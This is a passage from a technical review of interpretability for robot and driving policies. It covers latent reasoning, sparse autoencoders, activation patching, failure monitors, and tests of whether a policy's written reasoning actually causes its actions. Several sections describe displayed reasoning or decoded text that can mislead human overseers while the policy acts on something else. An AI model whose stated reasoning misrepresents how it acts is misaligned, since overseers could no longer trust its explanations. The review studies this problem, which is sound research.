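A third option is to keep the reasoning while the robot runs but store it as numbers. Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, replaced chains of about 250 tokens with as few as six latent vectors. They began with a "teacher" network that reasons in text and used rewards to pick out its best and worst chains for each task. A "student" network learned to produce the vectors, z, and a separate language model, the verbaliser, learned to turn them into words. The loss for this part is

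L = −E[log σ(β(log(p(τ⁺|z)/p₀(τ⁺)) − log(p(τ⁻|z)/p₀(τ⁻))))]

Here τ⁺ is the best chain and τ⁻ the worst, p is the probability the verbaliser gives a chain when provided with the vectors, and p₀ is the probability without them. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the vectors make the good chain more likely relative to the bad one, so the vectors have to contain information that distinguishes the two.

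The student also predicts a short path through the image as a series of points. A second network generates the robot's actions from the student's internal activity as it predicts those points. This process took up to 89.3% less time than earlier policies that reason in text took. The student's smaller size probably explains part of that saving, since it has 3 billion parameters and one of the policies it was compared with has 7 billion.

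A verbaliser can still put Fast-ThinkAct's reasoning into words on request, but it plays no part in choosing the actions. Like Zhang and Wu's picture decoder, it could mislead a person without affecting the robot, for example by writing "cup" when the vectors represented a bowl. The vectors may also contain information that never appears in the text. A person who reads a mistake can't fix it by editing the words, because the robot uses only the vectors.

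Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, go further and never translate the reasoning into text. They argue that words are too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "put the cup on the shelf" may cover dozens of short action sequences and gives little indication of which one the arm needs now. Words are also a poor way to specify exact positions and forces.

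Their policy generates a set of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and uses them to choose a series of movements. To keep the vectors from becoming a code that only one network can use, they require a second network, a slowly updated average of the first, to predict the right actions from the same vectors. They describe the result as shareable and verifiable, meaning that another copy of the network can use it, but a person could not check it.

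On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, layouts and goals of familiar tasks, the method averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gain was largest where copying a memorised movement wouldn't work. Success rose from 26.8% to 39.3% when objects were in new positions, and from 24.8% to 37.1% when the goal changed. Wu and colleagues also report that the method completed more subtasks than π0.5 on two real robots, by 40.4% on one and 26.3% on the other. Their main simulated comparison didn't include the same network reasoning in text, so these gains don't show that reasoning in numbers works better than reasoning in words.

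## Finding interpretable features inside a trained policy

TacitVLA writes no text before it acts, and Fast-ThinkAct reasons in vectors, but both networks still produce thousands of internal numbers each time they choose an action, as does every VLA that wasn't designed to be interpretable. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers search a trained network for features, which are patterns of activity that each represent one thing, and test which features affect the robot's actions.

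The approach leaves the policy unchanged, so engineers can train whatever network works best and examine it afterwards. They don't have to label training images, as Hristov and colleagues did to give colour its own axis, or make the policy base its decisions on a list of concepts that may be incomplete. They also examine what the network computes, which may differ from what it learned to display.

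The search can also find features that nobody thought to name. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes one in π0.5 that became active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training recordings, then excluded those moments, only 1.38% of the training tokens, when they trained a new policy. When someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took at least four times as long to reopen it. It still completed all 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials.

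### Reading single neurons

An activation is a number that one part of a network produces while processing an input. Each layer of a VLA produces a list of activations for every token, which may be a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or part of the next movement. In the stacking task, one activation might rise whenever the gripper is above the red block.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues interpreted individual neurons without recording any activations. They studied the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum:

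FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The list has the same form as the network's final output, so the researchers could use it to find which tokens the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in the vision-language model underlying π0 raised the probability of "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Neurons with a recognisable pattern were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained policy outputs only actions.

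To test whether such words were related to movement, the researchers chose 10 or 20 neurons associated with speed and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The gripper moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones.

On a real UR5 arm running a version of π0, altering the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and altering the "slow" neurons shortened the predicted movements. Random neurons had little effect, and adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than altering the chosen neurons. The "high" and "fast" neurons barely changed anything, perhaps because the robot's usual movement was already high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unaltered actions while the researchers recorded what the altered network would have done, so the test doesn't show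 whether a slowed robot would finish the task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of "slow" neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have no single meaning because a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. It spreads each feature over several neurons, which also help represent other features. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these features. Like a VAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder usually outputs more values than it receives, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input.

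Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, published in November, trained an SAE to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ αᵢ

where x is a list of activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and αᵢ is the activity of feature i. The first term makes the features keep the information in x. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity, so it is efficient to give each recurring thing its own feature. Training needs no labels.

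In their illustration, a robot is lowering its gripper towards a bowl, and six features have these values:

| Feature | Activity |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper about to close | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm about to move down | 0.5 |

The policy is about to close the gripper but does not represent the gripper as near the bowl. Someone watching would see the gripper close on nothing, and couldn't tell whether the policy had the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early. The features suggest that it closed the gripper too early.

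Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that the large majority of features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. A person can learn little more from such a feature than that the scene resembles a certain recording. Other features were general, such as ones that became active during grasps in many different scenes. Training on small sets of robot recordings produced more memorised features, while training on DROID, a large and varied collection, produced more general ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) divides the general features further, into those that reflect the current situation and those that give evidence of what comes next, which would be more useful for warning someone.

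Ahmed and colleagues argue that much of the apparent memorisation came from Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged the activations of all the tokens at each moment. Ahmed's team analysed each token separately and found many features that kept their meaning in new episodes. An experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), also suggests that averaging loses important information. When they replaced π0.5's activations with the output of an SAE that averaged over the 50 tokens of a planned movement, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE had captured more than 95% of the variation in its input.

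An SAE also represents each feature with a single number, but something like the gripper's position varies in several dimensions, so the SAE may split it into many features that each cover a small range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead groups three numbers into one feature. The researchers edited such features where the network processed an object's name, to make a robot pick up a different object from the one in the instruction and put it in a basket. This worked in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% for ordinary SAE features. The ordinary features did better on some other measures, including one test of edits to the image tokens.

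### Giving features names

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Swann and colleagues labelled a sample of features by hand as general or memorised and trained a classifier to sort the rest, but a person had to look at the episodes to say what a feature represented. Ahmed and colleagues automated the naming, using a list of concepts such as "bowl grasped". They kept a name only if, in episodes not used to choose it, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active. In simulation, the simulator showed whether each concept was true.

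This brings back a fixed vocabulary, which can have gaps just like the one a user teaches before training. But an analyst can add a word without retraining the policy.

A feature's name can accurately describe when the feature is active but mislead people about what happens when it is strengthened. Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the robot worked. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from 25% or less. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Strengthening the feature for one direction reduced movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%.

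In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (May 2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues tied features to events in the robot's motion instead of to text. Their program finds the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the gripper's path. These points tend to mark moments such as reaching an object or releasing it. The program groups similar moments within each task and ranks the features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments, so nobody has to inspect the features one by one.

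The researchers then set the top-ranked features in OpenVLA to zero, one at a time. Success fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Zeroing features chosen for being highly active throughout the task lowered it only to 63.5%, and zeroing random features made no clear difference. The ranking therefore finds features that affect the robot's success, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of each one remains unclear. The ranking could also miss events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

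### Copying activations from one run to another

Suppose a robot is told to put a mug on the left plate in one run and on the right plate in another, with the same camera image. In activation patching, a researcher repeats the second run but replaces one layer's activations with those recorded in the first. The effect of layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = M(run with layer ℓ replaced) − M(run without the replacement)

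where M is some measure of the output, such as how far to the left the planned movement ends. If the replacement shifts the movement towards the left plate, that layer's activations carry information about the side.

Grant and colleagues extended the method from a single moment to a whole attempt at a task. They used π0.5, which combines a vision-language model that processes the images and instruction with a smaller network, called the action expert, that generates the movement. They recorded the action expert's activations while the robot completed one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every step overwrote the activations in two of the expert's layers with the recorded ones. If those activations represented a goal, such as picking up the cup, the robot might reach for a cup in the new scene. If they represented a particular movement, the robot would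 repeat its old path.

π0.5 reproduced the first task's motion in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6%. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect. The figure was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, but only 57.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model.

The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. When they gave the policy activations recorded during block stacking, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. With the tasks reversed, it followed the recording in 18 of 26 runs. It never switched tasks in 49 runs without the recorded activations. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and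 closed on empty air if nothing was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies run movement programs tied to fixed positions, which would explain why VLAs often fail when an object is a few centimetres out of place. The experiment shows only that the two layers contain a specific movement, not how the policy arrived at it. They are the last of the expert's 18 layers, so the network had very little computation left to adapt the movement to the new scene. Even a policy that had planned its movement from the scene might repeat that movement if someone restored its final activations. Without the recorded activations, the physical arm did go to the object's new position.

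### How much policies use the instruction

Grant and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the instruction from two groups of LIBERO tasks. The scene usually makes the task clear in the Object group but is more ambiguous in the Goal group. The table shows success rates.

| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, no instruction | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
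| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction when the scene made the task clear, but all four policies needed it when the scene was ambiguous. SmolVLA failed every Object task without the instruction. In an earlier version of the study, which covered three models, Grant and colleagues concluded that vision completely dominates language. The later results show that whether it does depends on the task and the model.

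A policy can also need an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. It responded to the words describing the task but not to the "do not".

Probing can show whether information about the instruction reaches a policy's later layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, such as whether the gripper is holding a block. Grant and colleagues trained probes to identify which kind of instruction each policy had received, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time. The policies therefore contained this information even when it made little difference to their behaviour. A successful probe can't show that the robot uses the information, so researchers also need interventions.

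In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi tested which words in an instruction affect the actions predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's longer tasks and measured how the predictions changed when they replaced words with synonyms, replaced words with more general terms, reversed directions, named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the whole instruction.

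Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and deleted instructions. They reacted much less to synonyms and general terms, as they should. But they also reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, which made the task impossible. In GR00T N1.7, naming a missing object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

VLAs do still use nouns. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports that when a robot had two objects to choose between, editing its representation of the noun redirected it to the other object in every trial. Together, these results suggest that many policies use words mainly to choose between actions that the scene already prompts. If a person names an object that isn't there, the robot may therefore pick up something else instead of stopping.

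The results for π0.5 need some caution. Patching every layer separately is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi relied mostly on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from how the output responds to very small changes. When they checked the estimates by patching some of the layers directly, the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that changing "left" to "right" affects the movement, but not that the arm would go to the right.

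### When an intervention breaks the policy

Many of these methods come from research on language models, where a person can often name a feature from the text that activates it and check an edit by reading the output. With a robot, checking an edit can require a full attempt at the task. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that findings from language models don't transfer easily, partly because VLAs have several kinds of input and output and often combine different types of network.

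An SAE can break a policy even when nobody edits a feature. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in a middle layer of OpenVLA with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. A tiny error can make OpenVLA select the wrong one of its 256 action bins, and these mistakes add up as the robot moves. Continuous actions are harder to put into words but tolerated these errors better. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded more than 95% of the time in the same test.

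To avoid this problem when editing features, the researchers added only the change that the edit made to the reconstruction:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here h is the original list of activations, z and z′ are the features before and after the edit, and D is the decoder. Setting one top-ranked feature to zero in π0.5's action expert lowered the success rate by 81 to 96 percentage points, while the same kind of edit in its vision-language model lowered it by less than three points. We can't infer much from either result about what a feature represents, because a robot could fail after losing almost anything it needs, and it may keep working because other features hold the same information.

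Gentler edits are more informative. When Jin and colleagues made one feature in the action expert 50% stronger, the robot lifted a bowl about 6 centimetres higher, and a different feature added about 7 centimetres in another task. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. But one of the two features came from a random sample rather than from the event ranking.

When the researchers weakened features in the action expert, a small increase in edit strength cut the success rate from normal to almost zero. They therefore limited edit strength on a physical arm, where a sudden large movement could hurt someone. In the test on the arm, the robot had to approach either red or yellow chips. Weakening some features left the gripper farther from the requested colour, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

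### From research tool to warning

So far, only researchers with full access to the network have used these methods, and none of the studies tested whether an operator could use a feature. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor comes closest to something an operator might use. It tracks whether each named feature is active, how long it has been active and how often it switches on and off. It combines these values into a score and raises an alarm if the score stays too high. Because the score is a weighted sum, the monitor can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to the alarm.

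In simulation with π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations, without names, caught 95% and gave false alarms in 6%. On a physical arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

The monitor was much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. A language model turned each alarm into a short note based on the named features, and the note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. On the physical stove task, it was right in 3 of the 8 failures the researchers could score. The notes often confused failing to pick up the lid with failing to put it down in the right place, because the features for holding the lid sometimes became active when the hand was empty. An operator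 could use the alarm to decide when to stop the arm, but would still have to look at the lid to find out what had gone wrong.

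## Does the robot act on what it shows?

A robot's display can be wrong about the scene or about how the robot chose its action. Zawalski and colleagues' robot labelled a hammer "screwdriver" and reached for it. The text was false but probably faithful, because the movement reflected the same mistake. A robot could also describe a screwdriver correctly while a different part of the network decided where to reach. A person can catch a false description by looking at the table, but checking whether the robot used the description requires changing what the robot shows, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the action changes to match.

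### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, TacitVLA performs better because it learned to write reasoning chains, but its actions can't depend on any chain it writes.

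The stricter standard of faithfulness, called mechanistic, requires the written steps to cause the action. A looser standard, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the scene, the text and the action be consistent with each other, which someone can judge from a recording.

Foutter and colleagues define the strict standard for a driving policy that writes three steps before it plans a path. Step z₁ describes the scene, z₂ justifies a manoeuvre and z₃ names it, for example "keep lane". If o is what the car observes and a is the path it plans, a mechanistically faithful policy satisfies

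p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The term do(zₖ = z′ₖ) means overwriting step k with new text. The left side is the probability of each path after that change. The right side is the probability of each path given only the final step, averaged over what the policy might write after the new text. The two sides are equal only if the observation and the earlier steps affect the action only through the final step. If somebody replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even though the camera image had led it to keep its lane.

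Taken literally, this definition is too strict for most robots. A car that planned its path from the words "turn right" alone couldn't use its camera to see where the road goes, and an arm can't work out how far to move from "move left" alone. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the definition makes a strong assumption. A person watching a robot needs a weaker condition: changing the displayed item should change the part of the action it describes, in the way its meaning implies.

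### Why matching words and actions are not enough

Testing every step by intervention is slow, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency as a substitute. They check five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the named manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. Each check R gives 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the score for the whole text is the product:

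F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

With a perfect checker, a mechanistically faithful policy always scores 1, so a car that speeds up after outputting "slow down" does not have a faithful policy. But a score of 1 doesn't prove that a policy is faithful. Suppose one part of a network detects a red light and outputs "stop for the light", while another part detects the same light and applies the brakes. The words and the action would always match, but the car would still brake without the words.

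Consistency between a driving model's text and its driving can be misleading. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured how often two models' text agreed with their driving, by comparing each model's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down with the speed it requested. ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, often scored much lower, such as 47% when close to a crossing pedestrian.

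The researchers then replaced ORION's text throughout a drive on an empty road with a passage the model had written while braking. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over the next three seconds. The same words in random order had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's driving therefore depended on its text but not on the text's meaning, so the shorter paths are not evidence of faithful reasoning.

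Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its planned path over two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Its low agreement score came partly from timing, since the text often still called for braking after the car had almost stopped. As a control, the researchers put each model's own text back in, which changed nothing, so the editing procedure didn't cause these effects. However, Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real roads and tested in a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this weakened the model's vision and made the text's effects look larger than they would be on a real road.

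### What lies on the path to the action

We can rule out some unfaithful displays by looking at how the robot works. If information can't get from the displayed item to the motors, the item can't cause a movement. For each kind of display, the table lists its link to the motors and an intervention that would test that link.

| What a person sees | Link to the action | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
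| Value on a labelled axis | Only if the policy uses that axis, and other axes may hold the same information | Move the value from "red" to "blue" and see which block the arm picks up |
| Concepts in a bottleneck | The only input to the choice, but the scores may contain extra information | Change one concept and see whether the robot picks the matching skill |
| Sub-goal dot in Dot-to-Dot | The low-level policy's only information about where the cube should go | Move the dot and see where the cube goes |
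| List of steps in DreamCell | The command's only route to the arm | Change the destination in one step |
| Plan from a formal problem file | The planner chooses its steps from the file | Change a fact or goal in the file and plan again |
| Picture decoded only for display | None | Change the picture, and the action should stay the same |
| Predicted picture used as an input | Shares the path with the camera image and the instruction | Insert a picture of a different result |
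| Reasoning chain written before acting | Shares the path with the camera image and the instruction | Change the object or direction in the text |
| Text written after the action | None | Edit the text, and the action should stay the same |
| Named feature inside a network | Possible, but the name may not describe the effect | Strengthen the feature, or patch in its value from another run |

A robot's design can guarantee a link between what it shows and how it acts, as Dot-to-Dot and DreamCell do for their sub-goals. But when the policy takes several inputs, only an experiment can show how much it uses each one.

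In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied policies that generate future video, in latent form, and can use it when choosing actions. Blending up to 50% noise into the predicted frames changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of the two predicted frames, however, lowered success by 6–11% on familiar tasks and by 24–32% when the researchers had altered things such as the lighting or the camera position.

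These policies therefore used the predictions, but mainly for the order of events. A person viewing the same frames would probably pay most attention to where the cup ends up, which may affect the policy much less. The noise test doesn't show whether this is so, because a half-noisy picture of a cup on a plate still contains information about the cup. Replacing it with a clear picture of the cup in a bowl would be a better test.

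Another test is to run the robot without generating the predictions. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one network on simulated two-armed tasks. The version that learned to predict video but generated none while running succeeded in 91.8% of attempts. Two versions that did generate video succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%, and one that had never learned to predict video succeeded in 83.8%. But *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports that pictures generated while the robot was running improved performance by 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks. Whether a policy benefits from generating pictures while running seems to depend on the design and the task, so a result for one policy can't be assumed to hold for another.

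A predicted image can also accurately show what a robot will do without influencing its actions. The policy in *GreenWAM* (2026) predicts each short series of actions together with a video of them. In one failed attempt at arranging blocks, the video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order, so someone watching it could have foreseen the mistake, whether or not the video influenced the arm. In a failure with a randomised scene, the predicted video no longer matched what happened, so it would have been a poor warning.

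### Swapping the objects in a robot's reasoning

Trinh and colleagues tested how much DeepThinkVLA depends on its reasoning chain. They used a program to replace each object's name in the instruction or the chain with another from a fixed list, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts under each of four conditions.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
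|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the policy as usual | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written as usual, then objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and starting positions, and differ mainly in the chain. Supplying the correct chain raised success on all ten tasks, by an average of 47.8 percentage points. If the chain had only repeated what the policy could already get from the camera image, replacing it would have made no difference.

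Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate. Success remained 38.0 points below it. The policy depended on its chain, but much less than they expected. The gain also varied widely between tasks. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting a wine bottle on a rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%.

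The wrong instruction probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, but the policy may also do badly whenever its two texts disagree. The insertion method could also have contributed, because it doubled the markers around the chain's text. Reinserting the policy's own chain slightly changed its first action at the one moment the researchers checked, but they didn't measure the effect on success over whole attempts.

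All these figures come from LIBERO-Goal, where the ten tasks share one scene. The camera image can't show whether the person wants the stove turned on or the bowl moved, so the policy has to get the goal from words. In earlier tests with a correct instruction, swapping the objects in the chain lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by 19.3 points. The loss was 6.2 points on LIBERO-Spatial, where the words only distinguish between two identical bowls, and 4.7 points on LIBERO-Long, where the scene usually determines the task. On LIBERO-Object, where the robot always puts something in a basket, the loss was 3.2 points.

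Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the instruction. A chain can therefore seem unimportant on tasks where the scene already determines the goal, even if the policy would depend on it on other tasks.

A wrong name may also matter more when the object it refers to is in the scene. Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five swapped-chain attempts to turn on the stove. In three, the chain named something that wasn't on the table, such as a basket, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed the task. Five attempts at one task can only suggest a pattern, but this one fits the evidence that policies often use words to choose between actions the scene already prompts.

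How much a policy relies on its stated reasoning also depends on what it has to decide. When Lin and colleagues replaced a driving model's reasoning with unrelated text, its score for choosing the right navigation command fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own text but reversed its direction words at random, the score was 16.80%. But when a model with the same design had to plan a path to a target, unrelated text increased its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

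They also measured the contribution of the reasoning to each decision:

c = log p(d | v, ℓ, r) − log p(d | v, ℓ, r̃)

Here d is the correct decision, v the image, ℓ the instruction and r the model's reasoning, while r̃ is meaningless filler of the same length. The average was 1.81 for navigation commands, so the reasoning typically made the correct command about six times as probable. For paths it was only 0.09. A command such as "turn left" can come almost directly from the text, but the exact path depends much more on the image. The text could therefore be a good explanation of which way a car turns but a poor one of its exact path.

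### Training a driving policy to be consistent

Rewarding a policy for good actions doesn't reliably improve its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes, one trained only on demonstrations and one trained further by reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The further training often improved the planned path even when the explanation was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. But steering improved most reliably when the explanation had also improved.

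The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the five pairs. It learned to reproduce Gemini's labels on examples of consistent and inconsistent reasoning. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against held-out labels was 87%. During reinforcement learning, the policy earned one reward for planning an accurate path and another for text that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

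The table compares this training with other kinds, tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data. A text counts as consistent only if all five pairs pass. Path error is the average distance from the path an expert driver took, so lower is better.

| What the extra training rewarded | Consistent texts | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.7% | 6.117 |
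| Text that helps predict the answer | 25.0% | 5.546 |
| An accurate path | 43.4% | 4.169 |
| Reasoning that passes a test with swapped text | 43.9% | 4.196 |
| Text that agrees with an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.282 |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.324 |

Compared with rewarding only the path, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points but also raised path error by about 4%. Almost four in ten texts still failed at least one check. Gemini also judged the final results, so the figures partly measure how well the policy learned Gemini's standard. Pinocchio helped most with matching the path to the text, but rewarding agreement with an expert's reasoning worked better for describing the scene correctly.

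Training with swapped text scored almost the same on consistency as rewarding the path alone, even though it used interventions, which are closer to the strict definition of faithfulness. It may have made the policy depend more on its text without making the text more consistent, and the consistency score couldn't detect such a change.

Foutter and colleagues also edited dangers into 66 driving scenes, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, and checked whether the policy's text and path both responded appropriately. Both did in 7.6% of scenes for the policy trained with Pinocchio and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about two scenes, and both policies nearly always failed. The Pinocchio policy's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, but its text did in only 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the path responded to the danger when the text didn't. The policy may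 have reacted to something its text left out, or the car may have slowed for another reason.

### Choosing actions that match the plan

Another way to make a robot's actions match its stated plan is to leave the policy unchanged and reject actions that don't fit the plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a version of π0 that writes out its plan, the steps it has finished and the next step. The plans were usually right. On familiar tasks with the smallest training set, they were always right, and most failures occurred because the robot didn't carry them out. For example, it picked up the cream cheese after writing that it would pick up the soup.

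In the SEAL method, the policy proposes up to ten action sequences for the next step, and a simulator predicts the result of each. GPT-4o receives the written step, an image from the start of the attempt and an image of the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts on familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting a different pair of objects in the basket, it beat the alternatives by up to 15%. With a new camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17% above the next best method. Its success rate also rose as the policy proposed more candidates, although each extra one helped less.

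This check makes the written step a cause of what the robot does, because a different step would lead GPT-4o to accept different actions. The text still doesn't explain how the policy generated its candidate actions, and the check can't produce a better one if none of them would work. If the written step is wrong, a check that works correctly makes the robot more likely to carry out the mistake. Wu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the program could predict each result very accurately. A physical robot would need a world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could let the wrong action through.

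### Correcting the reasoning as the robot writes it

SEAL assumes that the plan is right and looks for actions to match. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, try to correct the text before the robot acts on it. Their system, TRUST, uses a separate network to estimate, after each token, the probability that the finished text will be correct:

V(o, r₁, …, rₜ) = P(the finished text is correct | o, r₁, …, rₜ)

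Here o is the observation and r₁ to rₜ are the tokens so far. If V falls below a threshold, TRUST considers the policy's ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability of w ∝ π(w) × exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

Here π(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, and g(w) is the log-odds that the text will turn out correct if it continues with w. ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates, and β controls the strength of the correction. The policy doesn't change, so any difference in its actions has to come from the text.

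The researchers tested TRUST on Alpamayo 1.5 and DeepThinkVLA. Another AI model judged whether the text was correct.

| Policy and measure | Without TRUST | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, correct texts | 75.9% | 90.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, collisions in all 888 drives | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, collisions in 300 difficult drives | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| DeepThinkVLA, correct statements about its grip | 69.3% | 90.2% |
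| DeepThinkVLA, correct choice of next action | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| DeepThinkVLA, successful attempts | 78.9% | 78.3% |

Better text led Alpamayo 1.5 to drive somewhat better. In one example, it planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the arrow was yellow. With corrected text, it slowed to a stop. The overall drop in collisions was not statistically significant, but the drop in the difficult drives was.

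Those 300 drives were the ones in which the original policy had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, so some improvement on a second run could be luck. But luck is a less likely explanation for TRUST's result because choosing the best of four complete texts, which took about the same time, left collisions on the same drives unchanged at 15.3%. TRUST made each decision take about 81% longer and introduced errors into 5.6% of the texts that had been correct.

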